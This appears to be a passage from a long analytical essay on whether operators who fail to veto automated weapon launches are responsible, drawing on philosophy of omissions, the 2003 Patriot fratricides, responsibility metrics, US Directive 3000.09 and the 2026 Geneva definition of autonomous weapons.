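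Clarke instead proposes that a person is responsible for omitting to do something only if she would have been able to do it had she intended to, or if she is responsible for the fact that she would not have been able to. He suggests that someone who decides not to act meets the control requirement for responsibility if she is responsible for that decision, had the power to intend to act, and would have been able to act if she had intended to.

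The table applies the ability principle, Fischer and Ravizza's test and Clarke's condition to five vetoes. Each entry shows whether, under that criterion, the careless operator can be responsible for *not stopping the launch*, assuming she is not to blame for the state of the equipment.

| Veto | Ability principle | Fischer and Ravizza | Clarke |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link works. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
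| The link is already dead. | No | No | No |
| The link works but would fail if she pressed "abort". | No | Yes | No |
| The link is dead, but a technician would reconnect it if she pressed "abort". | Yes | No | Yes |
| The link works, but software would prevent her from deciding to press "abort". | No | Yes | Yes |

All three agree about cases where the link simply works or is simply dead. Clarke's verdicts on the other vetoes seem the most plausible, but he built his condition to fit his judgments about such cases, so anyone who judges them differently has little reason to accept it. He calls it a programmatic sketch.

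The last row is the most contentious. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* sets out a challenge called the "No Principled Difference Argument". It holds that John is not responsible in "Sharks", that he is therefore not responsible in "Penned-In Sharks", and that he is therefore not responsible in "Sloth" either. Fischer and Ravizza reject the first step, from loose sharks to penned ones. Clarke rejects the second, from penned sharks to the monitor, because only in "Sloth" could John have saved the child if he had intended to. A critic will ask why an obstacle before the decision should matter less than one after it, when John cannot save the child in either case. Fischer has since returned to a limited asymmetry, in which responsibility for an omission requires the ability to act when the omission involves more than the person's own bodily movements.

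### Whether not intervening causes the deaths

Sartorio (2005), in *A new asymmetry between actions and omissions*, explains the difference by what acts and omissions can cause:

1. Responsibility for what someone did or failed to do carries over to an outcome only if that act or omission caused the outcome.
2. An act can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. If I remove a shield that was protecting someone from a bullet, I help cause his death, even if another person would have removed it.
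3. An omission cannot cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, because it neither creates a threat nor helps one along.
4. So responsibility for an act can carry over to an unavoidable outcome, but responsibility for an omission cannot.

On this account, the operator is responsible for not pressing "abort" even if the link is dead, but her responsibility can carry over to the passengers' deaths only if the link works.

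Sartorio also doubts the usual verdict on "Sloth". John's decision not to help is an act, and he is clearly responsible for it. But the child dies because John did *not* decide to help, which is another omission. Sartorio compares this to giving a poisoned patient a placebo instead of an antidote. The patient dies from not receiving the antidote, and the placebo matters only because it took the antidote's place. Simply asserting that John is responsible for not deciding to help would assume what the example is meant to prove. Clarke, too, has no firm view on whether John is responsible for that omission, but he still thinks John is responsible for not saving the child.

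The third premise is the easiest to question. Suppose the operator's veto works, but a neighbouring battery would have shot down the same aircraft if she had used it. She could have stopped the interceptor that killed the passengers, but she could not have prevented their deaths. Many people will say that letting it fly helped to cause the deaths. Sartorio replies that if so, stopping it would also have caused them, by leading the other battery to fire, which seems absurd. Sartorio leaves open whether to restrict her claim to threats that the person could not have stopped at all. The restricted claim would still cover a dead link, because the operator could not have stopped even the interceptor that was launched. *Causation and Responsibility for Omissions* argues that a causal asymmetry does not solve the puzzle.

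### Who answers for the dead link

Suppose the link is not working because a technician skipped its weekly test. The operator can correctly say that pressing "abort" would have made no difference, and the technician can correctly say the same about repairing the link, since the operator was never going to press the button. If being unable to prevent the deaths excuses each of them, nobody is responsible for the launch, even though they would have stopped it if both had been careful.

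*How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio, 2004) describes a case with the same structure. A chemical leak will cause an explosion unless two workers in different rooms each press a button at the same moment. Neither presses the button, and the plant explodes. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, but Sartorio thinks both are responsible for it, because two wrongs should not cancel each other out when together they produce the harm. On her account, their joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, though neither worker's individual omission did, and each is responsible for that joint failure.

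In a second version, a machine is supposed to press the other button, but that button sticks. Sartorio says the remaining worker is lucky and is not responsible for the explosion, although he is responsible for not trying to prevent it.

If this reasoning applies to the battery, the careless operator's responsibility for the deaths depends on why the link failed. She is not responsible if lightning damaged it, but she may share responsibility if a technician neglected it. Similarly, Sartorio accepts that if somebody else in "Sharks" had neglected a duty to cage the sharks, that person and John would be jointly responsible for the child's death.

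This is hard to accept about the operator, because her evidence, her choice and the effect of her button are the same in both cases. The two workers also could have acted together at the last moment, whereas the technician's neglect came before the countdown began. By then the dead link was as much a fixed obstacle for the operator as the sharks were for John, and Clarke's condition would excuse her regardless of why the link was dead. Still, Sartorio is right that the technician should not escape responsibility merely because the operator was careless too.

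Others may have done more than fail to act. Suppose an officer certified the veto without testing it, and the base would not have allowed automatic firing without his signature. He helped cause the launch, because the battery would otherwise have waited for an order. He can't defend himself by saying that the operator never used her button. The commander who switched on automatic firing also acted, but if he reasonably relied on the certificate, he has a much better excuse than the officer. A designer who knew that the button would not work has hardly any excuse.

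Sartorio's "Planted Sharks" explains how an earlier act can make someone responsible for a later inability. In its example, a man cannot save a drowning child today because he released sharks into the water yesterday. He is responsible for failing to save the child because he is responsible for the sharks. Van Inwagen's related principle about facts, which Fischer quotes in *Reply to van Inwagen*, also allows for this, because its test is only whether a person was *once* able to prevent something. Both this principle and the tracing condition for meaningful human control give us reason to consider people who could have acted earlier. The operator herself may be one of them, if it was her job to test the link at the start of her shift and she didn't.

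### What the operator knew

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator believes her veto works. If she knows the link is dead, pressing the button is pointless, and she does nothing wrong by not pressing it. But she may have other ways to prevent the launch, such as shouting to the crew to cut the power. She may also have had a duty to report the fault, or to refuse to supervise the battery until somebody repaired the link. If she had known for an hour and told nobody, she could be responsible for the deaths even if she could not have stopped the launch during the final countdown.

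Sartorio points out that an agent's beliefs do not change what her actions or omissions cause. They do affect whether she is to blame for not trying to intervene. An operator who only suspects that the link is dead should normally press "abort" anyway, since a failed attempt does no harm and a successful one could save everyone on board.

She might also make the opposite mistake and believe that a working link is dead. She could then have stopped the launch, but had no reason to think so. Clarke allows for a further requirement for responsibility that would excuse her, such as that the person must not believe she would be unable to act. But if she had ignored a message that the link was working again, she would be to blame for her mistaken belief and probably for its results.

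### The moral crumple zone

If a launch kills civilians, the battery's log will record that a trained operator had an abort button and did not press it. The operator may then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for the failure of a system she had little control over, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

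One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room indicator showed only that the system had sent a relief valve the command to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut, and they took much of the early blame. A weapon's console could mislead its operator in the same way if it acknowledged "abort" commands without checking that the launcher had received them.

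It is unfair to blame the operator with the dead link for failing to stop the weapon, because the equipment made that impossible. If she was careless, she is to blame only for not trying to stop it. If she studied the track carefully and made a reasonable mistake, she did nothing blameworthy, whether or not her button worked.

Whether the link worked matters in practice, even if a careless operator with a dead link deserves as much blame as one with a working link. The two are equally careless, and only luck separates them. But blaming the first operator for the *deaths* would be a mistake about what went wrong. Retraining or replacing her would leave the dead link in place, so the next operator, however careful, could not stop a launch either. Sartorio's idea of joint responsibility was meant to stop two wrongdoers from excusing each other, but an organisation could misuse it to move most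 of the blame onto the person with the least power to find the fault.

An operator with a working intervention button can also be in a moral crumple zone if she has too little time or information to use it. We need evidence about how often people intervene successfully to determine whether real operators are in this position.

### Criminal liability for omissions and command responsibility

Criminal law usually punishes an omission only if the defendant had a duty to act. In the English case *Pittwood* (1902), a railway gatekeeper left a level-crossing gate open and went to lunch, and a train killed a man on the crossing. The court convicted him of manslaughter because his job was to keep the gate shut when trains passed. An operator whose job is to veto bad launches has a similar duty, but a soldier who happens to be in the control room may not.

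The prosecution must also prove the required state of mind. Gross carelessness can be enough for manslaughter, but the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge by default, so a careless operator would probably not be guilty of a war crime there.

Finally, the omission must have made a difference to the death. In *Morby* (1882), a father had not called a doctor for his son, who died of smallpox. The court quashed his manslaughter conviction because the evidence did not show that a doctor would have prolonged the boy's life. The ruling closely matches the verdict on "Sharks", and it would help an operator whose link was not working. She could still be charged with neglecting her duty, which is closer to what she is morally responsible for. Military offences such as dereliction under American law do not require proof that the neglect caused a death.

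Command responsibility makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable only if he had effective control over the forces, knew or, in the circumstances, should have known of the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish them. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined effective control as the *material ability* to prevent or punish the crimes. Unlike the court in *Morby*, the tribunal did not require proof that the commander's failure to act had caused them.

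A battery cannot commit a crime, so an operator who supervises one is not its commander under the doctrine of command responsibility. The doctrine could apply to her commander if he knew that she was deliberately letting unlawful launches proceed. He might have the material ability to prevent them even if her button did not work, because he could order the crew to switch the battery off.

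## Whether an operator can intervene in time

An operator with a working abort button has the power to stop a launch, but she may still fail to stop one that is wrong. To succeed, she has to get through four steps:

1. She notices that something may be wrong with the engagement.
2. She correctly judges that it should not go ahead.
3. She presses "abort" while there is still time.
4. The command reaches the weapon and stops it.

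Suppose an operator notices 60 per cent of wrongful engagements, correctly judges 70 per cent of those, and acts in time on 80 per cent of the ones she judges correctly, and that her command then takes effect 95 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but an operator who matched them would not be incompetent. Her chance of stopping a given wrongful engagement would be 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.32, so roughly two in three would go ahead.

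Because the chances multiply, improving a step that already works well achieves little. A perfect command link would raise her success rate only from 32 to 34 per cent, while noticing every wrongful engagement would raise it to 53 per cent. To stop 95 per cent of them, she would need every step to succeed about 98.7 per cent of the time. The steps also share the same few seconds, so an operator who spends longer checking a track has less time left to press the button. Testing the link checks only the last step, and Miller's demand for enough time and information concerns the first three.

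### What the default does with an inattentive operator

An operator who pays no attention, like one who runs out of time, does nothing, so the weapon fires under a veto rule but not under an approval rule. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose the software has classified a track as a missile, and the figures above describe how the operator handles any such track, whether the software is right or wrong. For example, she gives 60 per cent of these tracks proper attention and judges 70 per cent of those correctly.

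| Design | Launches at harmless aircraft | Launches at real missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 68% | 86% |
| Approval needed | 14% | 32% |

The 14 per cent are the cases in which the operator attends to a harmless aircraft, wrongly judges it hostile, and approves firing in time (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.95). Under the approval rule, the battery also fails to fire at about two in three missiles in a real attack (last column).

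The approval rule gives harmless aircraft no protection if, like the person in Article 36's example, she presses "fire" at every prompt.

The harm from a missed missile depends on what it would hit. Teaching slides on the American Patriot air-defence system (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2004) compare thousands of possible deaths from a missed missile with fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft. If we use 1,000 and 10 as round numbers, firing minimises expected deaths whenever the chance that the track is a missile exceeds about 1 per cent. On these estimates, an army has a clear reason to want its weapon to fire by default and to train its crews not to hesitate.

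### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In automatic mode, an operator can also abort an interceptor already in flight. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to misidentify. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's internal efforts after 2003 to improve Patriot operators' vigilance.

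During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against coalition aircraft, whose three crew members died. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. It also found that the system's operating protocol was "largely automatic", that operators had learned to trust the software, and that this approach suited heavy missile attacks better than the conditions in Iraq.

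The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, received no reply, and launched in self-defence.

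The inquiry found problems that the crew could hardly have discovered in that minute:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just the known threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the aircrew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
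- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery.

The RAF calls this last problem "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from wider information about the airspace, not that the machine acted alone. The summary says that the crew launched the missile but does not specify the firing mode. Hawley's account of what happened next implies that Patriot units were already using automatic mode.

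Of the four steps, the crew failed at noticing and judging. They had a button and a minute to use it, but almost everything they knew about the track supported the software's mistake. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An operator too slow to decide would therefore have saved the aircraft if the system needed approval to fire, but probably not if it fired unless vetoed.

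The stakes also differed from those on the MIT slides, because the supposed missile was heading for the battery. If a missile hit would kill ten soldiers and a mistaken shot would kill an aircrew of two, firing saves lives on average only if the chance that the missile is real is above one in six. This calculation leaves out the people who would lose the battery's protection, but it suggests that a default chosen for missiles aimed at cities may not be right for self-defence. US Central Command nonetheless found that the crew had followed the existing rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

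### An order that meant "fire"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. Hawley explains that units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Launches then required something close to human approval, whereas previously the operator had held a veto.

On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at once, and the Patriots destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

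Press accounts of Central Command's summary differ on the order. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary's statement that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", in violation of the proper procedures. The quoted wording fits Hawley's version better. If he is right, the launch required a positive human action, as Article 36 asked in 2013, and someone performed it without anyone having decided to fire. Requiring a positive action achieves little if the person taking it does not know what it will do.

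The accounts also disagree about what the operators saw. According to The Washington Post, they mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says there was no missile. He attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars, and says the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the supposed missile. If he is right, the crew were judging a track that did not correspond to any aircraft, so checking more carefully whether the aircraft was friendly would not have helped.

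Central Command's summary adds that the matching reports made everybody more confident. But a second check is worth less if its errors are not independent of the first's, as when an operator and software see the same radar data. If the same interference or software flaw fooled both batteries, the second report added no evidence that the first was correct.

After the launch, the operators had one more chance to terminate the engagement, while the missiles were in flight. White's father said the missiles hit less than ten seconds after his son saw them. An Army board still recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, and Central Command eventually decided against disciplining anyone. The recommendation shows that an operator can be blamed for not using an override that was available for only a few seconds.

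### Why the crews trusted the software

Most of the time, the crews had good reason to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, and Patriot units wrongly fired on two of them, or about one in every 20,500. But because there were so few enemy missiles, those two errors made up 18 per cent of the American engagements. An operator could watch friendly aircraft for weeks without seeing a mistake and reasonably conclude that the software was excellent. She needed to know how often an alarm was false, and she would have learned very little about that from ordinary use of the system.

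Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Army had repeatedly seen the software misclassify tracks in operational tests, but the results did not reach operator training. He identifies automation bias among the crews, meaning an unwarranted reliance on automation that leads people to monitor it poorly and accept its recommendations without thinking. The official board criticised training built on "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

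Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can, because people are very poor at watching a machine that almost always works. When it does go wrong, they need time to understand what is happening before they can judge whether to intervene. More automation often requires more training, because the operator has to understand how the software reaches its decisions, but the Army gave Patriot crews less training after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. He adds that officials claim "positive human control" even when there is little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

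If Hawley is right, the people who set the training budget help determine whether a veto will work, years before anyone needs to use it. The Army later added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the software's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

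The inquiries examined two failures and did not count the times a crew caught a false alarm and held fire, so they do not provide a success rate for vetoes. They are good evidence of how an attentive, rule-following crew can fail, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, but requiring approval before firing has its own dangers. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. The MIT slides give total flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. Hawley writes that the time available was often too short for the Air Force to approve a launch, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody died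 because of the policy. In a saturation attack, with many missiles arriving together, an operator who checked each one could be overwhelmed. Hawley therefore supports highly automated defence in that setting, provided its users accept that the system makes mistakes and learn from experience when to trust it.

### What experiments on responsibility measure

An experiment could supply the missing success rate. Researchers would give trained operators a long series of simulated engagements, including a few wrongful ones, and count how many of those the operators stopped under each default. Much of the psychological research that Oimann and Salatino (2025) of Belgium's Royal Military Academy review instead concerns whom people blame and how responsible they feel.

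Kneer and Christen asked people in Japan, Germany and the United States about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to blame the weapon itself. Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible whether he had sent a human pilot or an autonomous system, while German and American participants held him more responsible if he had sent the autonomous system. But people consistently blamed the commander who sent the autonomous system less than they blamed a human pilot who did the same harm, so removing the pilot did not transfer all of his responsibility to the commander.

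Caspar and colleagues found that both people who gave orders and people who obeyed them had a reduced sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. One common way to measure this is to ask people to estimate the delay between an action and its result, which they perceive as shorter when they act themselves than when their movement is passive. Oimann and Salatino worry that commanders of autonomous weapons might feel the same detachment, although Caspar and colleagues also found that people rated themselves as more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a human.

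Kneer and Christen studied people's opinions about a story, and Caspar and colleagues studied the effect of orders. Neither study gave participants a default attack to stop, so the findings are weak evidence about whether a veto would succeed. The timing method would also be hard to use on an operator who lets a countdown run, because she performs no action from which to measure the delay. Detachment might make her less watchful and so less likely to notice an error, but an experiment on vetoes would need to test this.

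### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much an operator contributes to what a weapon does. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an outcome x has probability p(x), then the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has none. For a weapon that classifies targets and leaves the final choice to an operator, let Y be the software's classification and Z be whether the weapon fires. The operator's share of responsibility is then:

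Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will fire. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know how the software classified the target. Only the operator can account for what remains, so the ratio is 0 if the classification determines whether the weapon fires and 1 if it doesn't help predict this at all. Douer and Meyer measure *causal* responsibility averaged over many engagements, not blame for a particular one.

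Suppose the software classifies half of all tracks as missiles, and the operator vetoes 2 per cent of its proposed launches and never fires at any other target.

- The weapon fires at 49 per cent of all tracks, so H(Z) is almost exactly 1 bit.
- If the software classifies a track as harmless, the weapon certainly won't fire, which leaves 0 bits.
- If it classifies a track as a missile, the weapon fires 98 per cent of the time, which leaves about 0.141 bits.
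- Each classification occurs half the time, so H(Z | Y) is about 0.071 bits and the operator's share is about 7 per cent.

In their own calculations, Douer and Meyer assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the software is. Her share falls below 20 per cent when the software is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from non-targets, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as good. She rarely changes the result because it is rational for her to rely on the software. Her share can rise again if she and the designers disagree strongly about how serious different mistakes are, because she then has reason to overrule the software even though it recognises targets better than she does.

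Douer and Meyer argue that simply putting a human in the loop can therefore be misleading, and they are right that an organisation should not present such an operator as the person who decides. But a low score for a rarely used veto shows that the operator seldom intervenes, not that she has little control. Suppose the software is wrong about 2 per cent of the launches it proposes. An operator who vetoes exactly those launches prevents every wrongful attack and scores 7 per cent. If she instead vetoes 2 per cent at random, she prevents hardly any wrongful attacks but gets the same score. If she tosses a coin over every proposed launch, her score rises to about 62 per cent. The assumption of a rational operator rules out the coin toss, but the formula does not, because it has no term for whether the target was really a missile.

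For the same reason, a working veto scores zero if the operator never has cause to use it, and so does a veto with a dead command link. The score also depends on which tracks we include. If we count only the launches the software proposes, Y never varies, and a single veto raises the operator's share to 100 per cent.

Douer and Meyer discuss an earlier measure that does distinguish these vetoes. It assigns an agent a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make her choice decisive. An operator with a working veto is already decisive, so she scores 1. If her link is dead, repairing it is the one change needed, so she scores 1/2. An operator with a forcing backup that somebody could switch off also scores 1/2. That score seems too high for a veto that doesn't work, and the measure also doesn't account for whether she could tell a right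 launch from a wrong one. Douer and Meyer reject it for system design because it evaluates a known set of past actions instead of averaging over future ones.

A better measure of control by veto would be the proportion of wrongful engagements the operator would stop. This is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, and it can be high even if wrongful engagements are so rare that she almost never intervenes. It also depends on how much time she has, which Douer and Meyer leave out. Their model can give an approval rule and a veto the same score, since she makes the final choice in both cases. But if she makes no choice before the deadline, the weapon engages under a veto and doesn't under an approval rule.

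### Why control does not add up

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) propose a score that includes time. They designed it for states that use autonomous software to attack computer systems, but its five dimensions would also suit an air-defence battery. The score is the weighted sum of the five dimensions, each marked from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Weight | What earns full marks |
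|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | The state has studied the system's behaviour across all the conditions of its use. |
| Predict | 0.25 | The state can list the possible targets in advance. |
| Override | 0.30 | A designated operator can abort at any time. |
| Time | 0.10 | She has hours or more between seeing an action and its becoming irreversible. |
| Audit | 0.10 | An outside body can review a record of every action. |

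A system could score 0.90 overall with full marks for everything except time, where it gets zero. Its operator would have an abort button that always works, but she could never stop an attack because each one would become irreversible at the moment she could first see it.

Whether 0.90 is enough depends on π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target in the set really is civilian. With Nayak and colleagues' illustrative values for the other parameters, the pass mark is 0.7π + 0.28. The system that leaves the operator no time to intervene would fail when π is 1, where the pass mark is 0.98, but pass when π is 0.85, where the pass mark is 0.875.

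The problem comes from adding scores for conditions that are each necessary. The four steps of a veto show the same effect. Their probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95 average 0.76, but the operator stops only 32 per cent of wrongful engagements because she must complete every step. If any one step had a probability of zero, she would stop none. Changing the weights would not solve this. Giving time a weight of 0.30 would lower the total for a system that allows none, but the system could still score 0.70 with full marks elsewhere.

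Multiplying all five marks would fix this case, but it would also penalise a battery that keeps no record of its actions, even if its human fail-safe is excellent. A record can't stop an attack in progress, although without one it is much harder to hold anyone accountable afterwards. A separate minimum for each dimension is more sensible, because different dimensions serve different purposes of control.

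Nayak and colleagues recognise the danger. Their own example is a system that passes with a total of 0.88 despite a mark of only 0.60 for override, so they also require a check on every dimension. When π is 0.85, the minimum for time is also 0.85, so the system with no time to intervene would fail. But any system that meets all the minimums also reaches the pass mark, so the total adds nothing to a full check and is useful only for rejecting bad systems quickly.

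The scores are also less exact than two decimal places suggest. Nayak and colleagues gave 0.91 to a hypothetical, well-governed defensive system, the only one in their study to pass at π = 0.85. When they had a large language model score the same system in three runs, it scored between 0.80 and 0.82 and failed. All the real cyber operations they examined failed under both sets of scores.

The treaty text that Nayak and colleagues propose omits the check on each dimension. A state could escape responsibility for harm by showing that the system's *total* score exceeded the pass mark at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. A state could meet the first condition even if its operators never had time to intervene.

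## What military policy and treaty texts say about override

An unused power to intervene could keep a weapon outside a rule's definition of an autonomous weapon, or it could count towards the control that the rule requires. American policy and the text that government experts agreed in Geneva in September 2026 are fairly clear about the definition but much vaguer about how much control is enough.

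### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The directive expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so an operator who could override a weapon but doesn't has not intervened. For example, a battery that selects its own targets and fires unless its operator presses "abort" is autonomous, however attentive the operator is.

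This classification does not depend on whether anyone can stop an attack. A "fire and forget" missile can be semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back, as long as the procedures for using it make it likely that its seeker will find only targets an operator selected.

Whether operators can override a weapon helps determine whether the department requires a senior review. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive exempts "operator-supervised" weapons from this review if they target objects, not people, and defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. It makes a similar exception for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must be designed so that operators can end an engagement before "unacceptable levels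 of damage occur", even when the weapon has malfunctioned.

This wording suits a gun that fires in bursts better than it suits an interceptor. An operator may be able to stop the gun before it does much harm, but even a single interceptor launch at an airliner is unacceptable. The directive also sets no minimum for how often operators must succeed in stopping the weapon, and the Patriot losses of 2003 showed that an override button may do little when the software has misled the crew.

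The directive allows weapons without an override to enter service if the senior officials approve them, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. All weapons, including those exempt from senior review, must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." The directive does not define "appropriate." According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The directive accepts a veto as a reason for lighter review in some defensive uses, but does not state that a veto alone provides enough judgment.

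A newer version may already have replaced the 2023 directive. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it, a deadline that fell in September. American targeting doctrine has also moved towards control by veto. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" instead of systems in which a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes future weapons and the official was describing present ones, but once those future weapons were in use, the official's claim would hold only if monitoring counts as being in the loop.

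### "Without intervention" in the Geneva text

The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered combinations of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in carrying out those tasks. The definition that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 keeps the same core. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, it covers one or more weapons that can identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention.

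In ordinary English, people intervene when they step in to change what is happening, so a supervisor who examines the track, agrees with the software and lets the engagement continue has not intervened. Somebody who favours vetoes could argue that she has, because her agreement is her part in the engagement.

The chair of the talks made it largely unnecessary to choose between these readings. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained before the adoption that "is capable of" governs everything that follows it in the definition. The group had considered and rejected wording based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A battery that would have fired with nobody at the console is capable of engaging without intervention, so the definition covers it however closely the operator watches, even if the operator aborts every launch.

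A commander's earlier instructions also do not count as intervention unless they are quite specific. The chair distinguished between naming a particular formation that military personnel have themselves identified, which can take a weapon outside the definition, and naming a class of targets from which the system chooses what to attack, which cannot. A commander who tells a battery to shoot down anything the software classifies as a missile has named a class, so the instruction does not take the battery outside the definition.

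The American directive makes almost the same distinction, and Just Security describes a case that is hard to classify under it. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. If the drones then hunt for the individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a human selected.

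The two definitions can also classify the same weapon differently. Just Security discusses the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons partly by how the military *intends* to use them, so it could treat the drone as semi-autonomous. If only a software setting or a standing order makes the drone wait for approval, the Geneva definition would seem to cover it even while a human approves every strike.

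A test of capability is still open to manipulation. Suppose a battery fires automatically, but only while an operator holds down a key. A government could claim that the battery falls outside the definition because it cannot engage anything without the operator, even if she never looks at the screen. Holding the key is arguably part of engaging a target, although it contributes nothing to identifying or selecting one.

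### Control over the weapon and control over its effects

The experts found it harder to agree on what power humans must keep. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final week of talks, delegates argue at length over the word order of the drafts' requirement for "human judgement and control". Israel objected that this phrase could suggest ongoing human control over the system while it operates, and supported "control and human judgment" instead. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same session, urged governments to attach "human" to both nouns. The chair's later summary of the adopted report uses the order Israel preferred.

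Irish amendments went further and would have had humans "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation, which comes close to requiring a working veto. Singapore replied that constant human control contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. This is a good objection to requiring a veto over every interceptor but a weak one for a weapon that searches farmland for an hour, and an exception for very fast defence would have met it. Turkey put on record that the agreed text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

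The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, does not insist on a veto in every case. Its delegate told the experts that the law requires humans to control a weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. By this standard, a weapon that nobody can stop might be lawful if its users have confined it tightly enough, and a veto would not make a weapon lawful if nobody could anticipate its effects.

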